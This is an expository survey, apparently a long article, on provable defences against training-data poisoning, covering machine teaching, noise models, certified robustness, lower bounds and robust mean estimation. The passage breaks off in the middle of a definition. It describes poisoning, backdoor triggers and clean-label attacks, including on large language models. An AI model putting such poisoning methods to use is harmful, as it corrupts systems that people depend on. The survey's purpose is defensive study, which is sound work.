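# Provable defences against training-data poisoning through robust learning algorithms

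## Poisoning as teaching, and what a provable defence promises

Training-data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A learning algorithm turns a set of examples, the training set, into a model. For instance, it can turn emails that people have marked as spam or not into a spam filter, or labelled photographs into an image classifier. Someone who can add or alter training examples can influence the model without touching the computer it runs on. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, point to attacks that affect less than 1% of the training examples and still badly distort a model's predictions. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs seems to stay nearly constant as the training set grows.

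A defender can search for the bad examples, or can change the learning algorithm so that they make little difference even if nobody finds them. These approaches overlap, since an algorithm may begin by discarding suspicious examples. Statisticians have long used the second approach, and it sometimes allows a proof that the damage will stay below a stated level whatever an attacker does within a stated limit. Understanding such a proof requires knowing what the attacker may do and what the proof guarantees, and it is easiest to start with the attacker.

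### Teaching a student the wrong lesson

Machine teaching is the study of how to design training data. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a teacher who knows the target model, θ*, and builds a training set from which a particular learning algorithm, the student, will learn it. In the paper's first example, the student has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, with points below it labelled negative and points above it labelled positive. The student needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to place the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which points to have labelled, it needs only around 10, because each label halves the remaining interval. A teacher can achieve any precision with two examples, a negative just below the threshold and a positive just above it. Chosen data can therefore be far more effective than random data, which helps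 attackers as well as teachers.

To write the teacher's problem down, one has to say what the student does with its data. The standard student practises empirical risk minimisation: it picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training set, where the loss is a number for how badly a model does on one example. Suppose four emails contain 1, 2, 6 and 7 links, the last two are spam, and the candidate filters each block every email with at least t links. The filter with t = 4 makes no mistakes and the filter with t = 2 makes one, so the student prefers t = 4. Many students also add a penalty, λ‖θ‖², that discourages large parameters. The teacher's problem then has two levels, one optimisation inside another:

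minimise over D: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + c·|D|

where θ̂ minimises Σ loss(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖² over the examples (x, y) in D.

The outer line belongs to the teacher, who wants the student's model θ̂ close to θ* and wants few examples in the teaching set D; the weight c settles how much she minds a large one. The inner line is the student's ordinary training. In the poisoning version a training set D already exists, θ* is the attacker's target, A is the victim's learning algorithm, and the attacker looks for a change δ to the data:

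minimise over δ: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + c·‖δ‖, where θ̂ = A(D + δ).

The second term keeps the change small, which makes it harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that continually adjusts its threshold to the mail it receives. An attacker who knows the algorithm sends the filter specially written emails until the threshold has moved far enough to let certain spam through.

Because the attacker's problem includes the learning algorithm A, an attack designed for one algorithm may fail against another. Zhu and colleagues show this with a student who must learn the slope of a line through the origin, y = θ*x. Say the true slope θ* is 2. Ordinary least squares computes y/x, so it learns this slope exactly from the single example x = 1, y = 2. Ridge regression, which adds the penalty above to least squares, computes xy/(x² + λ), so with λ = 1 it learns a slope of 1 from the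 same example. To teach ridge regression the true slope with one example, the teacher must raise the label to θ*x + λθ*/x, here 4, to offset the shrinkage. Least squares would learn a slope of 4 from that example.

Changing the algorithm therefore spoils an attack already made, but an attacker who learns of the change can solve the problem again. Keeping λ secret helps somewhat. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher unsure of λ cannot teach the exact slope with any finite training set, though she may be able to narrow λ down by questioning the student. This protection is weak, and researchers usually assume in their proofs that the attacker knows everything.

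An ordinary student's accuracy can drop suddenly as an attack gets stronger. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies a student that keeps updating on a stream of data while an attacker alters the labels. (The paper calls the honest source of the data the "teacher", and the attacker is a third party.) The attacker incurs a penalty C for altering labels. For a linear student and very large batches of data, the paper shows that the student settles on the straight line between the honest model and the attacker's target, a fraction 1/(C + 1) of the way along. If the attacker wants every label reversed, accuracy stays perfect until C falls below 1, when the student passes the halfway point and accuracy collapses. A logistic regression classifier trained on handwritten 1s and 7s showed a similar drop. Well-calibrated attackers who looked only one step ahead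 could do as well as attackers who knew the entire future stream.

Zhu and colleagues observe that nearly all students treat their data as random draws and do not anticipate being taught. A student who does anticipate it can sometimes do better, and their example is again ridge regression. The teacher wants to convey a slope of 1 and prepares the example (1, 2) for a student with λ = 1. The real student has λ = 2, so it learns 2/3 if it takes the example at face value. If it knows what the teacher assumed, it can convert the example to (1, 3) and learn 1 exactly. The teacher in this example is friendly. For hostile teachers, Zhu and colleagues offer only a research proposal, which is to treat attacker and learner as players in a repeated game and design robust learning algorithms that anticipate attacks.

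### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

The nine readings 6, 7, 8, ..., 14 have a mean of 10. If an attacker adds a tenth reading of 110, the total rises from 90 to 200 and the mean from 10 to 20. The two-level problem is simple arithmetic here, because adding a reading of 10t − 90 moves the mean to any chosen number t. The median, or middle value, moves only from 10 to 10.5, and would move no further if the attacker added a reading of a million instead.

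The mean and the median are both empirical risk minimisers. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the data, and the median minimises the total absolute distance. The only difference is that a reading's pull on the estimate grows with its distance under squared loss but stays the same under absolute loss.

Statisticians measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate beyond any bound. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives a version in which arbitrary observations are added to a good sample, and the fraction is their share of the enlarged sample. One added reading is enough to break the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/(n + 1) for n good readings, or 1/10 for the nine in the example. With eight hostile readings, the median is still no higher than 14, the highest good reading. With nine, it falls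 halfway between 14 and the lowest hostile reading, so the attacker can put it anywhere, and the breakdown point is 9/18, or one half. If the attacker replaces readings instead of adding them, the figures change slightly. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median, which means replacing five readings out of nine.

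*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) states that one half is also the upper limit for equivariant estimators, roughly those whose answer shifts with the data when all the data shift. Without some condition like this, the best estimator by this measure would be the useless rule "always answer 10", which no amount of bad data can change.

The breakdown point is also a crude measure because it ignores errors short of breakdown. After eight hostile readings the median may sit at 14, the top of the honest data, and by this definition it still has not broken down. A bound on the error at each level of corruption would be more useful, and the median has one. Kamath (2024) reports in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that if the n clean readings follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an attacker replaces a fraction η of them, with η below 1/3, then with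 probability at least 95% the median lies within a constant multiple of 1/√n + η of the true mean. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

### What the attacker may do, know and want

An attacker may insert, delete or replace training examples, or flip labels without changing the inputs. Sosnin and colleagues also distinguish attackers who can substitute any data they like from those who can only change existing examples by a limited amount. One attack of the limited kind, the clean-label attack, changes only the inputs, so a person checking the data would find every label correct.

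The corruption budget limits how much of the training data the attacker can corrupt, as a fraction η of the training set or a number k of examples. Papers count corruptions differently. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts insertions and deletions, so replacing an example or flipping its label amounts to two changes. A guarantee against ten such changes covers ten inserted images but only five relabelled ones. Sosnin and colleagues count modified examples, so a replacement counts as one.

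Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model's architecture and training settings, its starting parameters and even the order in which the examples arrive. Few real attackers know all of this, but the assumption is deliberately pessimistic because a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against one who knows less.

Attackers differ mainly in their goals. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the model's overall error. A targeted attacker tries to change the prediction on one chosen input without affecting the rest. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) mentions a company that wants a recommendation engine to favour its own product or mark down a particular competitor's. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner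 of an image. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a demonstration in which a small number of poisoned images carrying the pattern were enough to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor does well on ordinary test data, so its test score doesn't help to detect the backdoor.

### Three models of contamination

Theorems about poisoning usually assume that clean examples are drawn at random from some distribution and that an attacker then tampers with them under fixed rules. Three sets of rules recur, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines all of them.

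| Model | Which examples go bad | What the attacker sees first | Can the attacker pick clean examples to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Each with probability η, by chance | None of the sample; the attacker fixes one distribution of bad examples in advance | No |
| Malicious noise | Each with probability η, by chance | The examples so far, but not the later ones | No |
| Nasty noise | Those the attacker picks, about a fraction η | The whole clean sample | Yes |

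The last model, nasty noise, closely matches what statisticians call strong contamination. The attacker replaces a fixed fraction η of the sample under strong contamination, while under nasty noise the number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with rate η, but this difference rarely matters. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) treats strong contamination as the counterpart of nasty noise for unlabelled data.

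The final column of the table matters most. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of road signs, 40 of them showing a rare sign, and η is 5%. Under nasty noise, the attacker can choose about 50 photographs to replace, including all 40 of the rare sign, which leaves no trace of that sign in the data. Under malicious noise, coin tosses decide which photographs the attacker can replace, and they select only about two of the 40. The attacker can still use all 50 or so replacements for mislabelled copies of the rare sign, but about 38 of the original photographs remain, so a learner can at least detect that the labels conflict.

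Any learner that copes with malicious noise also copes with Huber contamination, and nasty noise is at least as hard as malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues asked how much harder it is for efficient algorithms, meaning those that run in reasonable time. If the learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, nasty noise is hardly any harder. They convert any efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with error of roughly ε(1 − η) + η. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise at rate η, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth or a thousandth of that rate. A claim that a learner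 tolerates 5% corrupted data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which noise model it refers to.

### Accuracy guarantees and pointwise certificates

Provable defences offer two kinds of guarantee, which people sometimes confuse. One is an accuracy guarantee, which bounds the trained model's error on new data, given assumptions about the clean data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives such a bound for learners that first remove outliers and then minimise the loss on the remaining data. The bound is approximate and assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to agree, and that outliers among the clean examples have little influence on the model.

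The number of training examples needed depends on how flexible the class of models is. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The link-counting spam filters can block or pass any single email with a link in it, depending on t. But no value of t blocks an email with 2 links and passes one with 6. A similar limit applies to any two emails, so the class has VC dimension 1. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, and hyperplanes in d dimensions have d + 1.

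Classes with finite VC dimension are exactly the ones that can be learned from clean data. Blanc and colleagues recall a classical result that, for any such class, a brute-force search for the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training examples reaches an error of the order of η even under nasty noise, and no learner can do better than that order. This search is empirical risk minimisation, the same principle that let one reading move the mean from 10 to 20, but with a different loss. Here the loss only counts mistakes, so a bad example adds at most one to any classifier's total, however extreme the example is. However, the search typically takes far too long to run.

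An accuracy guarantee limits the overall error rate but doesn't ensure that any particular input is classified correctly. A filter with a proven error of at most 1% may still get 100 emails in 10,000 wrong, and the proof doesn't rule out an attacker arranging for his own email to be among them. Balcan and colleagues point out that this limitation applies to the classical theory as a whole, because the attacker in the malicious noise model aims to maximise the overall error rate. A proof in that model therefore covers only untargeted attacks.

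A pointwise certificate fills that gap by proving, for one test input and one training set, that no attack within the budget can change the prediction. The largest number of changes for which the proof holds is the certified radius. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents its method as the first pointwise-certified defence against any sort of poisoning. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) compares the property with an older notion of stability, under which a prediction should probably stay the same when one example is replaced by a fresh random one. A certificate is a stronger guarantee, because the attacker may replace several examples and can choose them to target this particular input.

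A defender can compute a valid certificate from a poisoned training set without ever seeing the clean one. Suppose the prediction is the same for every training set within ten changes of the poisoned set, and the attacker made at most ten changes. Then the clean set is one of those training sets, so a model trained on it would have given the same prediction. Levine and Feizi's certificates work this way, with no assumption about where the data came from. They do need training to be repeatable, so that the same examples always yield the same model. The certificates of Sosnin and colleagues hold only for one fixed set of initial parameters and one fixed order of the data.

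A prediction that is certified not to change can still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a learner that ignores its training data and labels everything negative, much like the rule "always answer 10". Each of its predictions has a valid certificate against an attack of any size, but it is wrong on every positive case. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model predicts correctly and also certifies against a stated number of changes. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least ten, its certified accuracy at ten changes is 60%. This is still an average over inputs with known labels. For a new input, the user has a certificate but no label to check whether the prediction is correct.

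Balcan and colleagues seek a stronger guarantee, that the prediction is correct unless the attacker exceeds the budget or the true rule lies outside the class of models considered. The main version assumes the realizable setting, in which some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data. The guarantee is weaker in the agnostic setting, which drops that assumption. There the learner can err, but only on inputs where every low-error classifier in the class would also err.

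### Why surviving known attacks is not enough

Most defences come with no proof of either kind. Their designers run the published attacks against them and report that the attacks fail. These results are evidence that a defence works, but they give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, because an untried attack could do more.

The attacks that have been tried can be much weaker than the strongest possible ones, because attackers seldom solve their two-level problem exactly. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple cases of it are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves them all in reasonable time. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes how, for support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression, an attacker can reduce the two levels to one by replacing the student's inner problem with the equations its solution must satisfy.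 For other victims, attackers resort to shortcuts, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains. A defence that stops a shortcut has not been shown to stop stronger attacks. Once a defence is public, it also becomes part of A, so the next attacker optimises against it, much as the teacher raises her label from 2 to 4 when she learns of the ridge penalty. Attacks designed this way defeated several outlier filters.

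Average success rates can also mislead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that tests of targeted attacks report the average over randomly selected targets, although some inputs are far easier to poison than others. A 50% success rate could mean that an attack always works on half of the targets and never on the rest. The average would then understate the risk from an attacker who is content with any of the vulnerable targets. They add that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution, so a defender can't detect them by inspecting summary statistics.

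The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) judges most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors, whose poisoned examples look statistically ordinary. Sosnin and colleagues say that detectors trained to spot poisoned inputs, and methods that add noise or clip extreme values, tend to fail on new attacks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) cites the same concern as its reason for working on certificates.

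A proof puts an upper bound on the damage from both familiar attacks and ones nobody has thought of, but the bound can be loose. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish sound methods, which never certify anything false, from complete ones, which also certify everything that is true. Nearly all practical certificates are sound but incomplete, so a failure to certify may mean that an attack exists or that the proof technique is too weak to rule one out. If a method certifies an input against 10 changes and the best known attack needs 40, the real tolerance is anywhere from 10 to 39. Sosnin and colleagues can close this gap completely, and have so far done so for small, linear models.

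## The error a poisoner can force on any learner

No learning algorithm can prevent all the damage from poisoning. The proof needs only two kinds of input and two classifiers, and it also gives the size of the unavoidable damage.

### Two filters that the data cannot tell apart

Take the link-counting spam filters again, and suppose every email has either 7 links or 4. The filter with t = 4 blocks both kinds, and the filter with t = 6 blocks only the 7-link emails. One of these filters is correct, and the learner has to find out which. Emails with 7 links are spam either way, so the learner can tell which filter is correct only from the 4-link emails. Suppose these make up one ninth of honest mail.

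Under malicious noise at η = 10%, the attacker can replace about 100 of every 1,000 training emails, chosen at random. Of the remaining 900, 800 have 7 links and 100 have 4. He replaces his 100 with 4-link emails that carry the wrong label. The learner then sees 800 spam emails with 7 links, 100 emails with 4 links marked as spam, and 100 with 4 links marked as legitimate. If the other filter had been correct, the attacker's 4-link emails and the uncorrupted ones would have swapped labels, and the training set would have looked the same. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay at 80%, 10% and 10%. Either filter is wrong in one of the two cases, so in at least one case the learner picks the wrong filter at least half of the time. It then misclassifies every 4-link email, which is 11.1% of uncorrupted mail.

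Let ε be the share of the rarer input in honest data. That input reaches the learner with its correct label with probability (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label with probability η. These probabilities are equal when ε = η/(1 − η). Kearns and Li proved this bound in 1993, and the version here follows Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. It holds for any class containing two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another, as nearly every class of practical interest does. Equivalently, a learner that must keep its error below ε cannot tolerate malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error below 1%, the limit is a little over 0.99% corrupted data.

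Learning just below the limit is possible but takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε) by a margin Δ, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. In the spam example, the learner has to notice that one label for 4-link emails is slightly more common than the other. The ε/Δ² term is about 1,100 at a noise rate of 9% and about 110,000 at 9.9%.

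Random label errors are far less harmful. Diochnos shows that if each label flips with probability η, a classifier with true error R disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)R of the noisy labels. At η = 40%, a perfect filter disagrees with 40% of the labels and a filter with 10% error disagrees with 42%, so with enough data the perfect filter still has fewer disagreements. The bound on the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at this rate. Diochnos also shows that an attacker makes the problem no harder than random flips do if he can only choose whether to flip labels that were selected at random. The attacker in the spam example does much more damage because he can turn 7-link emails into 4-link ones, so that all his examples fall where the two filters disagree.

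### When the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt

Diochnos calls an attack "poisoning" only if the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, which excludes malicious noise. Nasty noise gives the attacker that choice and nearly doubles the damage in the spam example.

Now suppose 4-link emails make up 20% of honest mail. The attacker looks through the whole sample, tosses a coin for each 4-link email and reverses its label on heads. Each email has a 20% chance of having 4 links and then a 50% chance of reversal, so he corrupts it with probability 10%, which is allowed under nasty noise at that rate. Out of 1,000 emails, the learner sees about 800 with 7 links, 100 with 4 links marked as spam and 100 with 4 links marked as legitimate. The sample again looks the same whichever filter is correct, but the wrong filter now misclassifies 20% of honest mail. The same argument at any rate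 η gives a bound of 2η. Blanc and colleagues credit this bound to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002.

The learner receives the same mix of emails in both attacks. Under malicious noise, however, about 89 of the attacker's 100 replacements overwrite 7-link emails, which doesn't reduce the honest evidence about 4-link emails. Under nasty noise, every corruption replaces a piece of that evidence with a false one. The attacker can do this by flipping labels without changing any inputs, because he can choose which emails to corrupt.

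Both bounds apply to deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same email. A randomised model could instead toss a coin for each 4-link email. It would then get half of them wrong whichever filter is correct, for an error of 5.6% under the malicious attack and 10% under the nasty one. No learner can guarantee a lower error in this example, because a model that blocks 4-link emails with probability p errs on a fraction p of them in one case and 1 − p in the other, and one of these is at least a half. According to Blanc and colleagues, Cesa-Bianchi and others showed in 1999 that randomised predictions can beat the deterministic limits. But the coin-tossing model is never reliably right about the 4-link emails, even when a deterministic model would have guessed correctly.

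### Choosing the classifier that agrees with most of the data

Brute-force search for the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training examples matches both deterministic bounds, apart from sampling error. In the realizable setting, the correct classifier disagrees only with corrupted examples, about ηn out of n. The classifier that the search picks disagrees with no more examples than the correct one does, so with at most about ηn.

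Under nasty noise, the chosen classifier might also misclassify all ηn clean examples that the attacker removed, so it makes at most 2ηn mistakes on the original clean sample, an error of at most 2η. Under malicious noise, the removed examples were chosen at random, so the (1 − η)n clean examples that remain are still a fair sample of honest data. The classifier makes at most ηn mistakes on them, an error of at most η/(1 − η). If the class has finite VC dimension and the sample is large, the error on new data is close to the error on the clean sample. At η = 10%, the search therefore guarantees an error of at most about 20% under nasty noise and 11.1% under malicious noise, the same figures that the attacker could force.

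How long the search takes depends on the class of rules. Diochnos gives an easy case, rules that depend only on how many features from a list are present. The learner can take each possible count separately and choose the most common label among examples with that count. Monotone conjunctions are a hard case. For emails, these would be rules of the form "block any email that contains every word on this list". With 50 candidate words there are 2⁵⁰ possible lists, about a million billion, and no known shortcut always finds the best one.

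Conjunctions are also easy to learn from clean data. The learner starts with all 50 words on the list and strikes out any word that is missing from some spam email. But a single empty email labelled as spam would make the learner strike out every word, leaving a filter that blocks all mail. The fast method relies on clean data and the robust method is too slow, which is a common problem in this field.

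If a learner has unlimited computing time, malicious and nasty noise therefore force errors that differ by at most about a factor of two, and the learner can cope with either. Blanc and colleagues argue that the interesting differences appear only for efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Efficient learners that work for every distribution

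Blanc and colleagues prove that nasty noise is barely harder than malicious noise for efficient learners that must work for every distribution of inputs. Their proof deals first with the attacker's power to remove chosen examples, then with his ability to see the whole sample.

Suppose the attacker removes 4-link emails from the sample. What remains looks like an honest sample from a stream with fewer 4-link emails. A learner that copes with malicious noise on every distribution has error at most ε on this one too. In the real stream, a fraction 1 − η of the mail is like this, and a fraction η is the kind the attacker removed, which the learner could get wrong every time. Its overall error is therefore at most ε(1 − η) + η. For a learner with the best deterministic error under malicious noise, 11.1% at η = 10%, this comes to exactly 20%, so the converted learner does as well as the best deterministic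 learner under nasty noise.

To defend against an attacker who sees the whole sample, the learner can collect far more data than it needs and train on a random subset. The attacker still sees the full pool but can't predict which examples the learner will draw. Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved in 2025 that such an attacker does hardly better than one who had to fix a corrupted distribution in advance. If the learner needs n examples, their theorem requires a pool whose size grows with n⁴. That factor is a trillion when n = 1,000, so the result is about which problems have efficient solutions in principle and isn't a practical method.

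Some results previously known only for malicious noise now also hold for nasty noise. One concerns boosting, which combines many classifiers that are each only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. Another is a general bound by Kearns and Li. A learner that needs m clean examples can tolerate a noise rate well below 1/m, because its sample will probably contain no bad examples. Kearns and Li raised the tolerable malicious rate to the order of (log m)/m by running the learner many times on fresh samples, so that at least one of them is probably clean, and then testing the resulting models. For m = 1,000, this raises the rate from around 0.1% to around 0.7%, ignoring constants. Blanc and colleagues obtain the same order of tolerance for nasty noise.

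### Why testing the candidates can fail

A learner that usually works can still fail on an unlucky sample. With clean data, the standard remedy is to split a large sample into pieces, hold one back for testing, train a separate model on each of the others, and keep the model that does best on the test piece. If each model has a 50% chance of being good, the chance that ten models are all bad is about one in a thousand.

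Under nasty noise this remedy can fail completely, because the attacker sees every piece, including the test data. Blanc and colleagues prove this with a contrived learner. The correct rule gives every input the same label, and the learner usually finds it. A small fraction of the time, say 5%, the learner instead searches its training data for a special example containing a list of other inputs, then outputs a model that is right on the listed inputs and wrong on nearly everything else. The attacker plants special examples that list every input in the sample. All of them carry the correct label, so checking the labels would reveal nothing wrong.

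The bad models now score perfectly on the test data, because they have effectively received the answers, but they are wrong at least 99% of the time on fresh inputs. The learner can't use the test to tell them from the good models, so it ends up with a bad one about 5% of the time, however many models it trains.

Blanc and colleagues fixed this by removing the selection step. Their algorithm shuffles the sample, splits it into k groups and trains a model on each. For every new input, it picks one of the k models at random and uses that model's prediction. Its error is therefore the average error of the k models, which with high probability is not much above the original learner's expected error under attack.

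This needs proof because the attacker can coordinate his corruptions across the groups. Before the attack, the groups are independent samples, and after the shuffle, the numbers of corrupted examples in them are also independent. Suppose the attacker could, even very rarely, make the average error across all the groups too high. Then a random group from those rare occasions could be used to attack a single run of the learner. Conditioning on a rare event hardly changes the distribution of a random one of many independent groups, so this attack would be permitted. But it would push the learner's expected error above its guaranteed level, which is impossible.

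The method makes the learner's average performance dependable but doesn't improve it. If a learner's error is 2% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth, selecting the best of several models on clean data would almost always give 2%, while averaging gives about 11.8%, the mean over all the runs. Blanc and colleagues avoid most of this loss in their conversion by first making bad runs rare. Their paper was the first to show that efficient amplification of any kind is possible under nasty noise.

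### A secret that one attacker can hide and the other cannot

An attacker who can remove examples is a serious problem for a learner that is only guaranteed to work for one known distribution, because the remaining data can no longer be treated as a sample from another distribution that the learner can handle. Blanc and colleagues use this in the problems they construct to prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

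The construction divides the inputs into two parts. Labels in the value part come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient algorithm that lacks its secret key. Labels in the key part encode a long string of bits from which the learner can work out the key, and many inputs repeat each bit. The construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

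The learner is given the distribution, so it can calculate roughly how many clean examples of each bit to expect. Under malicious noise the attacker can't selectively remove those examples. To hide a bit, he has to add about as many examples with the opposite label, and the learner then marks the bit as unknown because the labels conflict. He can add enough examples to do this to only some of the bits. The string is a codeword from an error-correcting code, so the learner can use the remaining bits to narrow the possibilities to a short list. It then tests each candidate on examples from the value part.

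Under nasty noise, the attacker can relabel every example of a bit, so that a 1 looks like a 0 and no example contradicts it. The code uses only strings that are almost all 0s, so the attacker needs few corruptions to turn every 1 into a 0. The key part then looks the same for every possible key. The learner is left with only the value part, where it can do no better than guess without the key.

This result shows a limit on what efficient algorithms can do in general, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, because the problem is artificial and the noise rates in the proof are tiny. To guarantee a gap of a factor r, Blanc and colleagues set the nasty noise rate at 2⁻⁸ʳ, which is already one example in 65,536 when r is 2.

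### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The learner in this construction succeeds because it detects contradictions, which many learners do not do. Blanc and colleagues define an ICE ("ignore contradictory examples") learner as one that first deletes any pair of examples with the same input and opposite labels. Some standard algorithms behave this way without an explicit deletion step. If labels are +1 and −1 and the algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages of a label times some function of the input, the two terms from a contradictory pair cancel.

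For ICE learners, the gap between the noise models shrinks to a factor of two. If an efficient ICE learner tolerates malicious noise at 10%, then some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%, with almost the same accuracy and on the same fixed distribution. Suppose an attacker under nasty noise replaces a 4-link email marked as spam with another example. An attacker under malicious noise can get the same effect with two corruptions. He adds a copy of the email marked as legitimate, so that the learner deletes both, and then adds the replacement. The malicious attacker at 10% can therefore do anything the nasty attacker can do at just under 5%, and the ICE learner already withstands him.

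Blanc and colleagues also use a hidden key to prove that the factor of two is necessary, again if one-way functions exist. An attacker under nasty noise can reverse the labels on half of the key examples, which leaves equal evidence for every bit and its opposite. An attacker under malicious noise can't remove clean examples, so reaching the same balance requires adding as many false examples as there are clean key examples, about twice as many as the nasty-noise attacker has to change.

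The learner in this second proof chooses each bit at random, with odds that depend on how strongly the evidence favours one value. If it took a majority vote instead, the attacker could make a bit certain to be wrong by adding just one more false example than there are clean ones. Randomness prevents this, as the coin tosses did for 4-link emails. Most of the bits chosen this way are still correct, and an error-correcting code recovers the key from them.

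Discarding contradictory examples is a natural way to clean noisy data, but it throws away evidence of where an attacker has tampered with them. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether this ever hurts the learner on a natural learning problem, since they only know of classes they built for the purpose where it does.

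## Estimating an average from partly hostile data

Brute-force search works despite nasty noise, but it can take far too long, as with the 2⁵⁰ possible word lists. Efficient algorithms for estimating an average come close to the best accuracy any learner could reach. Averaging is also the usual test case for robust statistics, because many harder tasks reduce to it. A covariance is the average of a product of deviations, and most training algorithms repeatedly average gradients, the directions in which each example would push the model.

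If each example is a single number and the data follow a bell curve, the median has an error of order η, which no estimator can beat. When each example contains d numbers, the error of every efficient method known before 2016 grew with d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error depends on η but not on d. The paper assumes strong contamination, which is closely related to nasty noise.

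### An attack that no single point gives away

Suppose each example is a list of d = 10,000 measurements. In clean data, each measurement independently follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the task is to estimate the 10,000 averages. The error is the straight-line distance between the list of estimated averages and the list of true ones. With n = 4 million clean examples, the sample mean has an error of about √(d/n), or 0.05.

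Clean points lie far from the true mean. A clean point's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so its distance is about 100. Nearly all clean points lie between 97 and 103 units away.

An attacker with η = 5% replaces 200,000 of the examples with points that are also 100 units from the true mean, but all in the same direction. A rule that discards points unusually far from the centre would keep them all. Together they move the sample mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5, a hundred times the sampling error.

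The attack works only because the bad points all shift the mean in the same direction. If the attacker scattered them in random directions at the same distance, the learner might have no way to tell them from clean points, but their effects would mostly cancel and the mean would move by only about 0.01. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* concludes that a learner only has to find groups of bad points that shift the mean in the same direction, rather than every bad point.

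Such a group greatly increases the variance of the data in the direction it pulls the average. The clean points have variance 1 in that direction, and the gap of 100 between the two groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475, for a total of about 476. The variance at right angles to the attack is still about 1. The learner can find the attack's direction without knowing it in advance by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between all pairs of measurements. This eigenvector is the direction of largest variance, and standard methods compute it efficiently.

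### Medians in many dimensions

The obvious way to extend the median is to take it separately for each measurement. Each of these medians has an error of order η, but if all 10,000 are off in the same direction, the combined error is of order η√d. Suppose the attacker makes each bad point 1 unit too high in every measurement. No single measurement looks odd, since a clean one is often 1 unit from its average. The bad points raise each median by about 0.066, so the whole estimate is off by 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6. The coordinate-wise median does worse than the mean on this attack.

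The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. As with the ordinary median, every example pulls on it with the same force. In 10,000 dimensions the clean points are all about 100 units away and pull in nearly perpendicular directions, so their pulls mostly cancel. The estimate moves about 5.3 units before the pull of the clean points balances the pull of the bad ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof by Lai, Rao and Vempala that the geometric median's error can also be of order η√d.

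The Tukey median does much better. For bell-curve data, its error is of order η, with no dependence on d. Projecting all the data onto a line in any direction and taking the ordinary median gives a good estimate of the true mean's position along that line. The idea is to find one point that agrees with these estimates in every direction at once. The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute in general, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. One related method with the same accuracy checks a set of directions whose number grows like a power of 2ᵈ, and for d = 10,000, 2ᵈ has more than 3,000 digits.

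### A test based on variance

A large variance reveals the attack in the example. To get a guarantee, one also needs the converse, that the mean is accurate whenever no direction has a large variance. This requires an assumption about the clean data, which researchers call stability. A clean sample S with true mean μ is (η, δ)-stable if the following two conditions hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of S:

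|average of v·(x − μ) over S′| ≤ δ

|average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ − 1| ≤ δ²/η

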